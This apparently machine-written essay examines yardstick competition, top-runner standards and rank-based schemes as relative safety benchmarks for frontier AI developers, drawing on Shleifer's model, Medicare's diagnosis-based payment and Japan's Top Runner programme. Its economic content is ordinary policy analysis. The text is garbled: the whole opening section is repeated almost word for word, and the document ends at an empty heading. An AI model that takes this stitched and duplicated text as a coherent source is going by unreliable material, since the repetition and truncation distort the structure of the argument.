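# Yardstick competition and top-runner standards as relative safety benchmarks for AI developers

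## What it means to judge a firm against its peers

Yardstick competition ties a firm's price, payment or allowance to the average performance of comparable firms, excluding its own. A top-runner standard makes the best performance now on the market the minimum that every firm must reach by a target year. Regulators have mostly used such rules to hold down costs and energy use, for example among regional water companies in Britain. Japan has applied top-runner standards to household appliances and cars since 1998, according to the International Energy Agency's page *Top Runner Programme* (2024). Both rules are relative benchmarks because the standard changes as firms' performance changes. By contrast, a regulator sets an absolute floor in advance, and a firm must meet it whatever its peers do.

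Until the 1970s, "yardstick competition" meant competition between private firms and a state-owned firm that served as their benchmark, according to *Yardstick competition* (Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard, 2000), a study for the Dutch government's economic research bureau. The study traces the modern sense to *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985), which proposed tying the price a regulated firm receives to the costs of identical firms.

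A regulator could in principle do the same for AI safety. It would compare frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and hold each to a standard based on the others' results.

### The regulator's problem

A firm nearly always knows its own business better than its regulator does, a gap economists call information asymmetry. Armstrong and Sappington (2006), in *Regulation, Competition, and Liberalization*, explain that a monopoly supplier learns from its daily operations how much customers want the service, the lowest cost at which it could deliver that service now, and how far it could lower that cost over time. If regulators knew all this and could keep every promise they made, they could require the monopoly to provide the right services at the lowest cost, and a second firm would bring no further benefit.

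The same article contains a small model of the losses caused by the regulator's lack of information. A monopolist's cost per unit is either low or high, with equal probability, and only the monopolist knows which. The regulator wants the service to continue in either case, so it has to offer terms on which a high-cost firm can survive. But a low-cost firm could then claim to have high costs and keep the difference on every unit. To get it to report its costs truthfully, the regulator has to leave it the same profit, which equals the cost gap times the quantity sold at the high-cost price. The regulator can shrink that profit by raising the high-cost price so that customers buy less, but the lost sales are inefficient. It ends up accepting some excess profit and some inefficiency.

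Regulating safety poses much the same difficulty as regulating cost. If a regulator wants developers to make their models harder to misuse, a developer might reply that a stronger safeguard would take a year to build and would spoil the product for ordinary users. The developer may be right. Its engineers have some idea, but the regulator has very little, so any fixed target is partly a guess. If the target is too low, every developer passes by doing what it already planned to do, and if it is too high, nobody can comply and the regulator has to grant exemptions or punish firms for failing at something impossible.

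A regulator can get round this by comparing a firm with others in the same position. A developer will struggle to argue that a safeguard is impractical when a similar company has already shipped it. As Canoy and colleagues point out, the regulator only has to find out which firm is the most efficient, not what the most efficient way of producing something is. If a better technique becomes available to the whole industry, firms will adopt it to beat each other, and the regulator can tighten the standard as their results improve, even if it never hears of the technique.

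Judging a firm against its peers works only to the extent that the firms face similar conditions. Armstrong and Sappington's article shows this in a companion model where two firms sell the same product and compete on price. When their costs always match, neither firm has a cost advantage and the price falls to cost. The less closely their costs match, the more profit they can expect. The two firms compete directly, with no regulator comparing them, but the same reasoning applies when a regulator does, because one firm's result is informative about another only if their circumstances have a good deal in common.

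### What is feasible and what is tolerable

An absolute floor holds a firm to a fixed standard, regardless of how its peers perform. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

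Peers' results are evidence of what firms can do at present, whereas a fixed safety floor reflects a decision about how much risk the public should bear. The best firm in an industry may therefore still be too dangerous, and the worst may already be safe enough that pushing it further would waste money.

In practice, regulators often mix the two. According to the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation*, comparison is generally one element of a hybrid scheme. Safety regulation also uses relative standards. European transport authorities, for example, apply the principle that a new system may carry no more risk than the existing state of the art.

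### Average, best performer, rank

Relative benchmarks come in three families, which differ as the following example shows. Five hypothetical AI developers, A to E, have safety scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A safety score is any measured indicator of how safe a developer or its models are, with higher scores meaning safer. For now, we assume that the regulator can measure it accurately.

| Developer | Score | Average of the other four | Distance from that average | Still to gain under a top-runner target of 0.9 | Rank rule (last place penalised) |
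|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.650 | +0.250 | 0 | no penalty |
| B | 0.8 | 0.675 | +0.125 | 0.1 | no penalty |
| C | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2 | no penalty |
| D | 0.6 | 0.725 | −0.125 | 0.3 | no penalty |
| E | 0.5 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 0.4 | penalty |

Under yardstick competition, each developer's benchmark is the average score of the other four. The best performer, A, therefore faces the lowest benchmark, 0.65, and the worst performer faces the highest, 0.75. Leaving out a developer's own result lets it keep the whole benefit of any improvement it makes. If A improves from 0.9 to 1.0, its own benchmark stays at 0.65, while the benchmark for each of the others rises by 0.025. If the regulator used a single average of all five, A's improvement would also raise A's own benchmark.

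A top-runner rule takes its level from A alone. The regulator requires every firm to reach 0.9 by the target year, which leaves A with nothing to do and E with a long way to go. The rule's advantage is that A has shown 0.9 is possible, at least for itself. The regulator still has to judge whether E can reach it with different models and perhaps a different way of releasing them. Until the next revision, the standard works like a fixed floor set at the market leader's level.

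A rank-based scheme uses only the order of the developers' scores. The regulator penalises whoever comes last, or the worst quarter, or rewards the top. Canoy and colleagues call the version with prizes "carrot regulation" and cite an Israeli programme that paid bonuses to the best-performing schools. One drawback of penalising the last is that if all five developers scored between 0.95 and 0.99, one of them would still be penalised. But ranking needs the least precise measurements, because the regulator has to be confident that E is less safe than D and need not know by how much. The averages in the table, by contrast, are meaningful only if a step from 0.5 to 0.6 is comparable with a step from 0.8 to 0.9.

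Suppose a new generation of models is harder to control, and every score drops by 0.2. The peer averages also drop by 0.2, so each developer stands as far above or below its benchmark as before, and E is still last. A top-runner target based on the new results would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. A, B and C would have met an absolute floor of 0.65 before the change, but only A would meet it afterward.

This insensitivity is useful when regulators compare costs. If fuel becomes more expensive for every electricity company, none of them deserves to lose money over it, and a peer average adjusts without any work from the regulator. The same adjustment is a worry when regulators compare safety, because the public cares how dangerous the models are, and a developer that keeps its place in a deteriorating field has not protected anyone. I think this is the main difference between regulating costs by comparison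 and regulating catastrophic risk that way, and most of the difficulties with relative safety benchmarks come from it.

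## What it means to judge a firm against its peers

Yardstick competition is a form of regulation in which a firm's price, payment or allowance depends on the average performance of other comparable firms. A top-runner standard requires every firm to at least match the best performance now on the market by a target year. Regulators have mostly used such rules to hold down costs and energy use, for example among regional water companies in Britain. In Japan, top-runner standards have covered household appliances and cars since 1998, according to the International Energy Agency's *Top Runner Programme* (2024). Both rules set relative benchmarks because the standard changes as firms' performance changes. With an absolute floor, the regulator instead fixes the standard in advance, and a firm must meet it whatever its peers do.

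Until the 1970s, "yardstick competition" referred to a state-owned firm that competed with private firms and served as the measure for them, according to Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) in *Yardstick competition*, a study for the Dutch government's economic research bureau. They credit the modern sense to Shleifer (1985), who proposed in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* that the price a regulated firm receives be tied to the costs of identical firms.

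A regulator could in principle do the same for AI safety. It would compare frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and hold each to a standard based on the others' results.

### The regulator's problem

A firm nearly always knows its own business better than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. Armstrong and Sappington (2006), in *Regulation, Competition, and Liberalization*, explain that a monopoly supplier learns from its daily operations how much customers want the service, the lowest cost at which it could deliver that service now, and how much it could reduce that cost. If regulators knew all this and could keep every promise they made, they could order the right services at the lowest cost without needing a second firm.

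The same article models a regulator that doesn't know a monopolist's cost per unit, which is either low or high with equal probability. The regulator wants the service to continue in either case, so it has to offer terms on which a high-cost firm can survive. But a low-cost firm could then claim to have high costs and keep the difference on every unit. To get it to report its costs truthfully, the regulator has to leave it a profit just as large, equal to the cost gap times the quantity sold at the price set for a high-cost firm. The regulator can shrink that profit by raising the high-cost price so that customers buy less, but this is inefficient, so it ends up tolerating some excess profit and some inefficiency.

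A regulator setting safety targets faces much the same difficulty as one setting cost targets. Suppose it wants developers to make their models harder to misuse, and a developer replies that a stronger safeguard would take a year to build and would spoil the product for ordinary users. The developer's engineers have some idea whether this is true, but the regulator has very little, so any fixed target is partly a guess. If the target is too low, every developer passes by doing what it already planned to do. If it is too high, nobody can comply, and the regulator has to grant exemptions or punish firms for missing a target they could not have met.

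A regulator can get around this problem by comparing firms in the same position. A developer will struggle to argue that a safeguard is impractical if a similar company has already shipped it. Canoy and colleagues argue that the regulator only has to find out which firm is the most efficient, not what the most efficient way of producing something is. If a better technique becomes available to the whole industry, firms will adopt it to beat one another, and their results will all improve. The regulator can then see the improvement and tighten the standard, even if it never hears of the technique.

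Judging a firm against its peers works only to the extent that the firms face similar conditions. Armstrong and Sappington illustrate this with a companion model in which two firms sell the same product and compete on price. When their costs always match, neither has an advantage to profit from, and the price falls to cost. As the match weakens, expected profit grows. These firms compete directly, with no regulator comparing them, but the same logic applies to a regulator's comparison. One firm's result is informative about another only if their circumstances have a good deal in common.

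### What is feasible and what is tolerable

An absolute floor is a fixed standard that does not change with the performance of a firm's peers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

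Peers' results are evidence of what firms can do at present, while a floor reflects someone's decision about how much risk the public should bear. The two can differ, since even the best firm in an industry may be too dangerous, or the worst may already be safe enough that making it safer would waste money.

In practice regulators often mix them. *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation*, an online reference entry from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, describes comparison as generally one part of a hybrid scheme. Relative standards also exist in safety regulation. European transport rules, for example, include a principle that a new system may carry no more risk than the existing state of the art.

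### Average, best performer, rank

Relative benchmarks fall into three families, and an example shows how they differ. Five imaginary AI developers, A to E, have safety scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A safety score is any measured indicator of how safe a developer or its models are, with higher meaning safer. Assume for now that the regulator can measure it accurately.

| Developer | Score | Average of the other four | Distance from that average | Still to gain under a top-runner target of 0.9 | Rank rule (last place penalised) |
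|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.650 | +0.250 | 0 | no penalty |
| B | 0.8 | 0.675 | +0.125 | 0.1 | no penalty |
| C | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2 | no penalty |
| D | 0.6 | 0.725 | −0.125 | 0.3 | no penalty |
| E | 0.5 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 0.4 | penalty |

Under yardstick competition, the regulator compares each developer with the average of the other four. The best performer therefore has the lowest benchmark, 0.65, and the worst has the highest, 0.75. Leaving out each developer's own result lets it keep the whole benefit of any improvement. If A improves from 0.9 to 1.0, its own benchmark stays at 0.65, while the benchmark for each of the others rises by 0.025. If the regulator used a single average of all five, A's improvement would also raise A's own benchmark.

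A top-runner rule sets its level from A alone. The regulator announces that every firm must reach 0.9 by the target year, which leaves A with nothing to do and E with a long way to go. The advantage is that A has already shown 0.9 is possible. The regulator still has to judge whether E can reach it with different models and perhaps a different way of releasing them. Between revisions the standard stays at 0.9, so it works like a fixed minimum.

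A rank-based scheme depends only on the order of the developers. The regulator penalises whoever comes last, or the worst quarter, or rewards the top. Canoy and colleagues call the version with prizes "carrot regulation" and cite an Israeli programme that paid bonuses to the best-performing schools. If all five developers scored between 0.95 and 0.99, a scheme that penalises the last would still penalise one of them. But ranking needs the least precise measurement. The regulator has to be confident that E is less safe than D but need not know by how much, whereas the averages in the table are meaningful only if a step from 0.5 to 0.6 is comparable with a step from 0.8 to 0.9.

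Now suppose that a new generation of models is harder to control, and every score drops by 0.2. The peer averages also drop by 0.2, so each developer stands as far above or below its benchmark as before, and E is still last. A top-runner target drawn from the new results would be 0.7. An absolute floor of 0.65, by contrast, would have passed A, B and C before the change but would pass only A after it.

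Judging firms against a peer average ignores changes that affect them all equally, which is useful when regulators compare costs. If fuel becomes more expensive for every electricity company, none of them deserves to lose money over it, and the average adjusts without any work by the regulator. With safety, the same adjustment is a worry, because the public cares how dangerous the models are, and a developer can keep its place among its peers while all of them become less safe.

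### Why the idea appeals for AI

The chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe is very hard to quantify. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the rarity of catastrophes, their dependence on context, and a lack of empirical evidence. Researchers are still trying to estimate such risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure in which modellers first estimate how likely a harm would be without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimate how much the models add. The first step is hard to apply to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because no such baseline exists.

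AI developers' safety frameworks describe how they will handle severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike safety standards in aviation or nuclear power. Most rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are used as a proxy for risk but do not measure it.

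Comparing two developers is easier than estimating the absolute risk from either. A tester can put the same few thousand dangerous requests to both companies' models and count how often each complies. The counts don't give a probability of catastrophe, but they show which model did better on that test. Williams and colleagues claim more generally that comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) address a similar difficulty. An organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system often cannot establish the right answers against which to check either one, so they propose assessing the difference between the two. This method compares a system with the process it would replace, so it supports comparing companies only indirectly.

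The small number of companies also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier if it trails the best current systems by a year or less across a wide range of general tests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* put the number of frontier developers at three to ten, depending on how one counts. A regulator could examine each of that many firms closely. But each result strongly affects an average of four, and the comparator group (the firms whose results make up the benchmark) can change. A developer that slowed down to make its models safer might fall more than a year behind and drop out. If A left the invented group for that reason, the top-runner target would fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and the average facing E from 0.75 to 0.70, although no firm's safety had changed.

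AI developers meet the usual conditions for yardstick competition unevenly. Canoy and colleagues list four. First, there must be a market failure, which for utilities is normally monopoly. AI developers compete hard, but a catastrophe would fall largely on people who never bought the product, so customers give developers too little reason to prevent it. Second, the firms must hold private information, which AI developers plainly do. Third, the firms must be comparable. This is true of frontier developers in some respects and doubtful in others, since some publish their models' weights for anyone to download and others keep them in-house. Fourth, a regulator must be able to verify the results well enough to defend them in court. This last condition seems the least well met at present. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no standardised external audits of the developers'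 frameworks exist, and policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models.

A regulator also has to decide what consequences to attach to the comparison. A utility regulator can use it to set prices, but an AI regulator sets no prices and would need another tool, such as fines, conditions on releasing a model, or a risk allowance, meaning the share of a total cap on risk that it permits one developer to create. It could also just publish the scores. Canoy and colleagues think publication may work much like a financial incentive where staff already care about meeting the standard. This seems plausible for some AI companies but is untested as a general rule.

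Some developers already compare themselves with their rivals, reserving the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. A regulator's benchmark would have to overcome that incentive to weaken safeguards. Judging a handful of frontier developers against each other might move them towards the safest among them, but because each firm would help set the standard for the others, they might instead keep it low together.

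## How yardstick competition works

Shleifer considered a group of identical local monopolies, such as water companies that each serve one region. He showed that when the regulator ties each company's price to the costs of the others, each company, acting in its own interest, spends as much on reducing costs as a fully informed regulator would order.

### The model step by step

A company sells a quantity q(p) at price p, and each unit costs c to supply. By spending a fixed sum R(c), say on new pumps, it can bring its unit cost down to c. Each further cut costs more than the one before. The regulator chooses the price and can also pay the company a lump sum T out of taxes. The company's profit is

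(p − c) × q(p) − R(c) + T

A fully informed regulator would set the price equal to the unit cost c, because a higher price would turn away customers who value the service at more than it costs. It would also want the company to keep cutting costs until lowering c by another penny took q pennies of extra spending, since that cut saves a penny on each of the q units. At that point −R′(c) = q(p), where R′ is the rate at which spending changes with c. The lump sum would then cover R(c), so that the company breaks even.

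Suppose demand is q = 10 − p and the spending needed to reach unit cost c is R(c) = (8 − c)², so a company that spends nothing has a unit cost of 8. The stopping rule becomes 2(8 − c) = 10 − c, which gives c = 6. At a price of 6, customers buy 4 units, and the company has spent 4 on cutting costs. Customers gain q²/2 = 8, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay. Subtracting the lump sum of 4 leaves a welfare of 4.

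Cost-plus regulation, in which the regulator sets the price at whatever unit cost the company reports and refunds whatever it spent, removes the motive to cut costs. *技術選択とヤードスティック競争*, a Japanese-language exposition of the model, shows why. If p = c and T = R(c), profit is zero at every level of c, so the company has no reason to prefer a unit cost of 6 to one of 8. If reorganising is any trouble at all, it stays at 8. Customers then buy 2 units, and welfare is 2.

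Shleifer's rule changes only the source of the price and lump-sum figures. Firm i's price is the average unit cost of the other firms, and its lump sum is their average spending on cutting costs. Firm i can't change either figure, so it keeps all the money it saves and bears the full expense of its cost cutting. Its best choice is to cut costs until −R′(c) equals the quantity it sells, which is the same condition the regulator would use. Since the firms are identical, they all end up with the same cost, so the price equals that cost, the lump sum equals the spending, and profit is zero. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, state this as a formal proposition and add that it is the only outcome in which all the firms behave alike.

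In the example, a firm whose peers have an average cost of m does best by choosing c = 3 + m/2. If everyone starts at 8, one firm can spend 1 to cut its cost to 7 and earn 2 on its two units, for a profit of 1. The other firms can do the same. Once all of them are at 7, the best reply is 6.5, then 6.25, and so on towards 6. At 6, no firm can gain by changing its cost, and a firm that moved to 5 or 7 would lose 1.

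If the regulator cannot subsidize firms with tax money, it can set each firm's price at the other firms' average cost, including their spending on cost reduction. The result is second best because the price has to cover that spending, so customers buy less. Each firm then has fewer units to save on, so it invests less in cutting costs.

| Rule | Price | Unit cost | Units sold | Spent on cutting cost | Lump sum | Welfare |
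|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Yardstick with lump sum | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Yardstick without lump sum | 7.33 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 0 | 3.56 |

### What the result depends on

Leaving a firm's own cost out of its benchmark matters most when there are few firms. Suppose there are only two, and the regulator sets each one's price at the average of their costs but still bases the lump sum on the other firm's spending. If a firm cuts its unit cost by a penny, its price now falls by half a penny. In the example, both firms cut their unit costs only to 7.33 instead of 6, and welfare is 3.11 instead of 4. Each firm would keep 80 per cent of what it saved if there were five firms, and 99 per cent if there were a hundred, which would make the loss negligible.

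The firms also have to be comparable. Suppose half of a large group of water companies work in hilly country, where the starting cost is 9 instead of 8. The right unit cost is 6 on the plains but 8 in the hills. A regulator that ignored the hills and averaged across all the companies would set a price of 7. The companies on the plains would then each earn a profit of 1.5 because of their geography, and the hill companies would each lose 1.5. All of them would spend 2.25 on cutting costs, when the right amount is 4 on the plains and 1 in the hills. Armstrong and Sappington warn of this combination of hardship for some firms, unearned profit for others and the wrong amount of effort.

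Shleifer extended the scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. The regulator runs a regression of unit cost on features such as terrain or population density, and pays each firm the cost the regression predicts from its features. With one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a company serves hills or plains, this is the same as averaging the costs of each group separately. The method works only if the regression captures the differences that affect cost and firms can't change their features to get a better price.

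The regulator also has to keep its word. A firm that stays at 8 while its peers reach 6 loses 4. If its managers expect the regulator to cover the loss to keep the water running, they face the same incentives as under cost-plus regulation. The regulator must also not use a firm's good results to impose tougher terms on it in later years. The model assumes that firms choose independently, so it does not cover a group that agrees to stay at 8.

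Economists disagree about how much the regulator has to know. Harada and Yamauchi (2014), in *Yardstick Competition and Franchise Bidding*, count the need for enormous information about cost functions among the model's main weaknesses. Armstrong and Sappington stress that the regulator need not know the shape of either the demand curve or the cost curve. They are right about the curves, but the regulator does have to observe two separate figures for every firm, the running cost per unit and the one-off spending that lowered it, and a firm's accountants have some freedom in how they classify spending between the two. Harada and Yamauchi cite Meran and Hirschhausen (2009), who get similar results from a version that uses only total costs.

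### Why other firms' results are informative

Shleifer's model leaves out luck, which affects real firms. A separate line of theory, on relative performance evaluation, covers when a principal should judge one agent by the results of others. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) showed that peers' results are useful only for the information they provide about conditions the agents share, such as a rise in fuel prices. If luck affects each company independently, tying one company's pay to the others' results only adds noise.

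The gain from comparing firms shrinks quickly as they share less luck. Suppose the results of five firms each have a variance of one because of luck, meaning factors outside their control. The correlation between any two firms' luck measures how much of it they share. The regulator can subtract the full average of the other four firms' results from a firm's own result, or only the fraction of that average that leaves the least noise.

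| Correlation of luck | Noise left after subtracting the whole average | Best fraction to subtract | Noise left at the best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the comparison removes nearly nine-tenths of the noise. At 0.1, it removes about 3 per cent even when the regulator uses it as well as possible, and subtracting the whole average would add noise. Full subtraction reduces noise only when the correlation is above 0.2 with five firms, or above 0.5 with two.

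Reducing noise matters because firms and managers dislike risk. When results are noisy, a regulator must either compensate them for bearing that risk or accept weaker incentives. According to Armstrong and Sappington, Shleifer's rule in its pure form would expose risk-averse firms to too much risk once costs are uncertain. They add that it is still generally best to base part of each firm's reward on its peers' performance. They credit Mookherjee (1984) with showing that the ideal outcome cannot be achieved with risk-averse agents unless their luck is perfectly correlated.

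*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) analyzes the version that uses only the ranking of results. Two workers compete, and whoever produces more gets the larger of two prizes. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and any luck they share cancels out. Each works until the cost of a little more effort equals the gap between the prizes times the extra chance of winning that the effort brings. If the spread of their individual luck doubles, a little more effort changes the odds half as much, so the prize gap must double to keep effort the same.

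Comparing firms can also get them to tell the truth about their costs. With a single monopolist, the regulator has to leave a low-cost firm some profit to stop it from claiming high costs. In a second model that Armstrong and Sappington describe, the regulator asks two firms with correlated costs to report them. When a firm reports a high cost, the regulator pays it extra if the other firm also reports a high cost and fines it if the other firm reports a low cost. On average, a firm that really has high costs breaks even, because the other firm probably has high costs too, while a firm that lies loses money.

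The size of the bet needed depends on how strongly the firms' costs are correlated. Suppose a low-cost firm gains 1 by lying. If its neighbour has low costs with probability 0.7 when its own are low and 0.3 when its own are high, the good payment must exceed the bad one by 2.5 to deter the lie. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the difference must be 50. In theory any correlation is enough, but splitting a difference of 50 evenly between a reward and a fine means a fine of 25, which few firms could pay. Armstrong and Sappington note that the scheme runs into problems when payments are limited or firms are risk-averse.

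*Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) presents a model, designed with hospitals in mind, that divides a hospital's productivity into two parts. One part is common to the industry, such as operating techniques available to all, and the other is particular to the hospital. Comparing hospitals removes the profit a hospital could make by hiding the common part, but not the profit from hiding the part particular to it.

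### Medicare's payment by diagnosis

The largest scheme of this kind pays American hospitals. Until 1983 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, largely refunded hospitals' costs. The prospective payment system that replaced this pays hospitals a flat sum for each admission, based on the national average cost of treating the patient's diagnosis and adjusted for local wages and for urban or rural location. Shleifer pointed out the similarity to his proposal. Tangerås notes that the average includes each hospital's own costs, but that this hardly matters with so many hospitals.

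Hospitals responded by shortening stays. A team from RAND, an American policy research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles compared patients from before the change (1981–82) with patients from after it (1985–86). *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) covers 14,012 of them, who had one of five serious conditions such as pneumonia or hip fracture. The average stay fell by 24 per cent. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 16.1 to 12.6 per cent, but that is a poor guide to quality because patients who go home earlier are more likely to die somewhere else. The share who died within 180 days, adjusted for how sick patients were on admission, changed little, from 29.6 to 29.0 per cent.

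The team did find harm in patients' condition at discharge, which did not affect the payment. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarises the full study of 16,758 patients in 300 hospitals. The share of patients who left hospital in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22 per cent, and the number sent to their own homes while unstable rose by 43 per cent. Of the patients who were unstable at discharge, 16 per cent died within 90 days, compared with 10 per cent of those who were stable. Overall mortality still fell, so the team concluded that other improvements in care outweighed the harm.

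The whole country switched to prospective payment at once, so Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990) had no control group. In *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment*, they tried to separate the reform's effect from existing trends. They concluded that hospital care was already improving and continued to improve, that mortality was unaffected, and that the reform made unstable discharges home more likely. Cutler (1993), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments*, used the fact that the new system raised some hospitals' average price and lowered others'. Where the price fell, more of the deaths occurred in hospital or soon after discharge, but the gap closed within one or two years. Some patients at those hospitals seem to have died sooner, with no eventual increase in deaths.

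The Medicare results don't isolate the effect of comparing hospitals, because the reform both replaced refunds with a fixed price and based that price on other hospitals' costs. Hospitals would also have had a reason to shorten stays if officials had guessed the fixed price. Basing it on the national average made the price roughly right and gave officials a way to lower it as hospitals' costs fell. The results are therefore good evidence that hospitals respond when they can keep their savings, but weaker evidence for yardstick competition itself.

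Other countries have since adopted payment by diagnosis, with less uniform results. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior* (Mahgoub, Aljaber and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six comparative studies. The English study may be the most convincing, because it used Scotland, which did not adopt the system, as a control. Stays became significantly shorter in England, and the effect grew over time. In Beijing, costs per case fell by 12.6 per cent, but hospitals also treated a smaller share of surgical cases, so they may have been choosing easier patients. The review found no systematic fall in German stays. *Does the implementation of a new payment system for hospital services induce changes in the quality of health care?* likewise found that the average German stay dropped from 7.8 to 6.8 days between 2004 and 2010, no faster than in the decade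 before. *Association of the Swiss Diagnosis-Related Group Reimbursement System With Length of Stay* (Kutz, Gut and colleagues, 2019) followed 2.4 million Swiss patients and found much the same for stays, along with more readmissions and fewer deaths in hospital after the 2012 reform.

Some of the savings may also have come from shifting costs to patients. In one Chinese reform, *The Impact of DRG-Based Payment Reform on Inpatient Healthcare Utilization* (2025) estimated that total spending per stay fell by 13 per cent and the insurer's payments by 25 per cent, while patients' out-of-pocket payment rate rose by 8 per cent.

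Diagnosis is the observable difference used to make hospitals comparable, as terrain is for the water companies, but hospitals record it themselves. A hospital that records its patients as sicker gets an easier benchmark without treating anyone differently. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, studied hospital discharges in five American states from 2011 to 2019. The number in the highest-paid severity categories rose by 41 per cent. The researchers estimate that it would have risen by only 13 per cent if hospitals had kept coding patients as they did in 2011, and they link the change in coding to $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019. Some of the new coding was probably more accurate.

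### Railways, water and telephones

Japanese regulators use yardsticks to cap the prices of regional transport monopolies, including railways. Harada and Yamauchi cite three studies, by Mizutani (1997), Mizutani and colleagues (2009) and Harada (2012), which estimated the railways' cost functions and found that the yardstick led them to reduce costs. However, the standard cost in Japan is the average over all the firms, including the one whose price the regulator is setting. Harada and Yamauchi calculate that, with two firms, a firm under Shleifer's rule makes an effort to cut costs whenever the saving is worth more than the trouble, while under the Japanese rule the saving has to be worth at least twice the trouble. They prefer franchise bidding, in which firms compete for the right to run the service, partly because the regulator can strengthen the incentive to cut costs through the subsidy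 it offers.

In Britain the regulator caps water companies' price increases at inflation minus a percentage X. Canoy and colleagues, in *Yardstick competition*, treat this as a yardstick because the regulator judges the companies against each other. They note that the water regulator had to protect quality with separate rules, as Medicare did. American regulators used a similar cap for local telephone companies, where the technology changed so fast that the yardstick needed almost constant revision. British universities received research money according to their measured research output, and they competed harder for it, at some risk to their teaching.

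### When the thing compared is safety

A water company under Shleifer's rule needs no bonus for cutting its costs, because the money it saves is its own and the regulator only has to let the company keep it. An AI developer that makes a catastrophe less likely mainly prevents losses to other people, and comparing it with other developers does not by itself change that.

Suppose that when a developer spends x on safety, the expected harm to the world is 100/x, measured in the same money. Spending plus harm is lowest at x = 10, where the harm is also 10. If the developer bears only 4 per cent of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it will spend 2 and leave a harm of 50. Telling it what its rivals achieved does not change this calculation. Suppose the regulator then pays it 0.96 for every unit by which its expected harm is below its rivals' average, and charges it the same rate for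 every unit above. The developer now bears the full cost of any additional harm, so it spends 10. If its rivals are in the same position, they also spend 10, and the regulator neither pays nor charges anyone.

The peer average in this scheme only determines who pays whom. The incentive comes entirely from the rate of 0.96, which the regulator has to choose. In the water model the regulator doesn't have to choose a rate, because a pound saved is worth a pound. For AI, the regulator would need to estimate roughly how much harm a given safety improvement prevents, but comparing developers was appealing largely because nobody can estimate such risks well. A crude rate may still be much better than none. If the rate left the developer facing only a quarter of the harm, the developer would spend 5, and the harm would fall from 50 to 20.

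Spillovers cause a further problem. Armstrong and Sappington point out that when one firm's spending also lowers its rivals' costs, the firm gets no reward for that benefit and its own permitted price falls. In the safety example, a developer that published a technique that cut each rival's expected harm by 5 would lose 4.8 in payments, although with four rivals the public would be better off by 20. A regulator could leave such gains out of the benchmark or pay for shared research separately, but it would first have to trace which improvements came from whom.

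Payments would also have to depend on a safety score, since nobody can observe expected harm, and the hospital example shows that whatever the score leaves out can suffer. Tangerås suggests a remedy for Medicare that would also apply to AI developers. Each hospital would still earn a bonus for costs below its peers' average, but at a higher rate if an indicator of its quality was good. He sees no conceptual difficulty in this and thinks the greatest obstacle is finding good objective measures of quality.

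## How Japan's Top Runner programme sets its targets

Japan began regulating the energy efficiency of refrigerators, air conditioners and passenger cars in 1979 under the Energy Conservation Law, and officials based the targets largely on what manufacturers told them about possible improvements. *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (Arakawa and Akimoto, 2015) cites a study by Kimura which found that these standards achieved little, because officials seldom revised them and mostly negotiated them with the industry. In 1998, with the Kyoto Protocol's emission cuts to meet, the government amended the law so that officials would start from the best product already on sale when setting targets. The new Top Runner programme began with 11 products.

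### From the best model to a target

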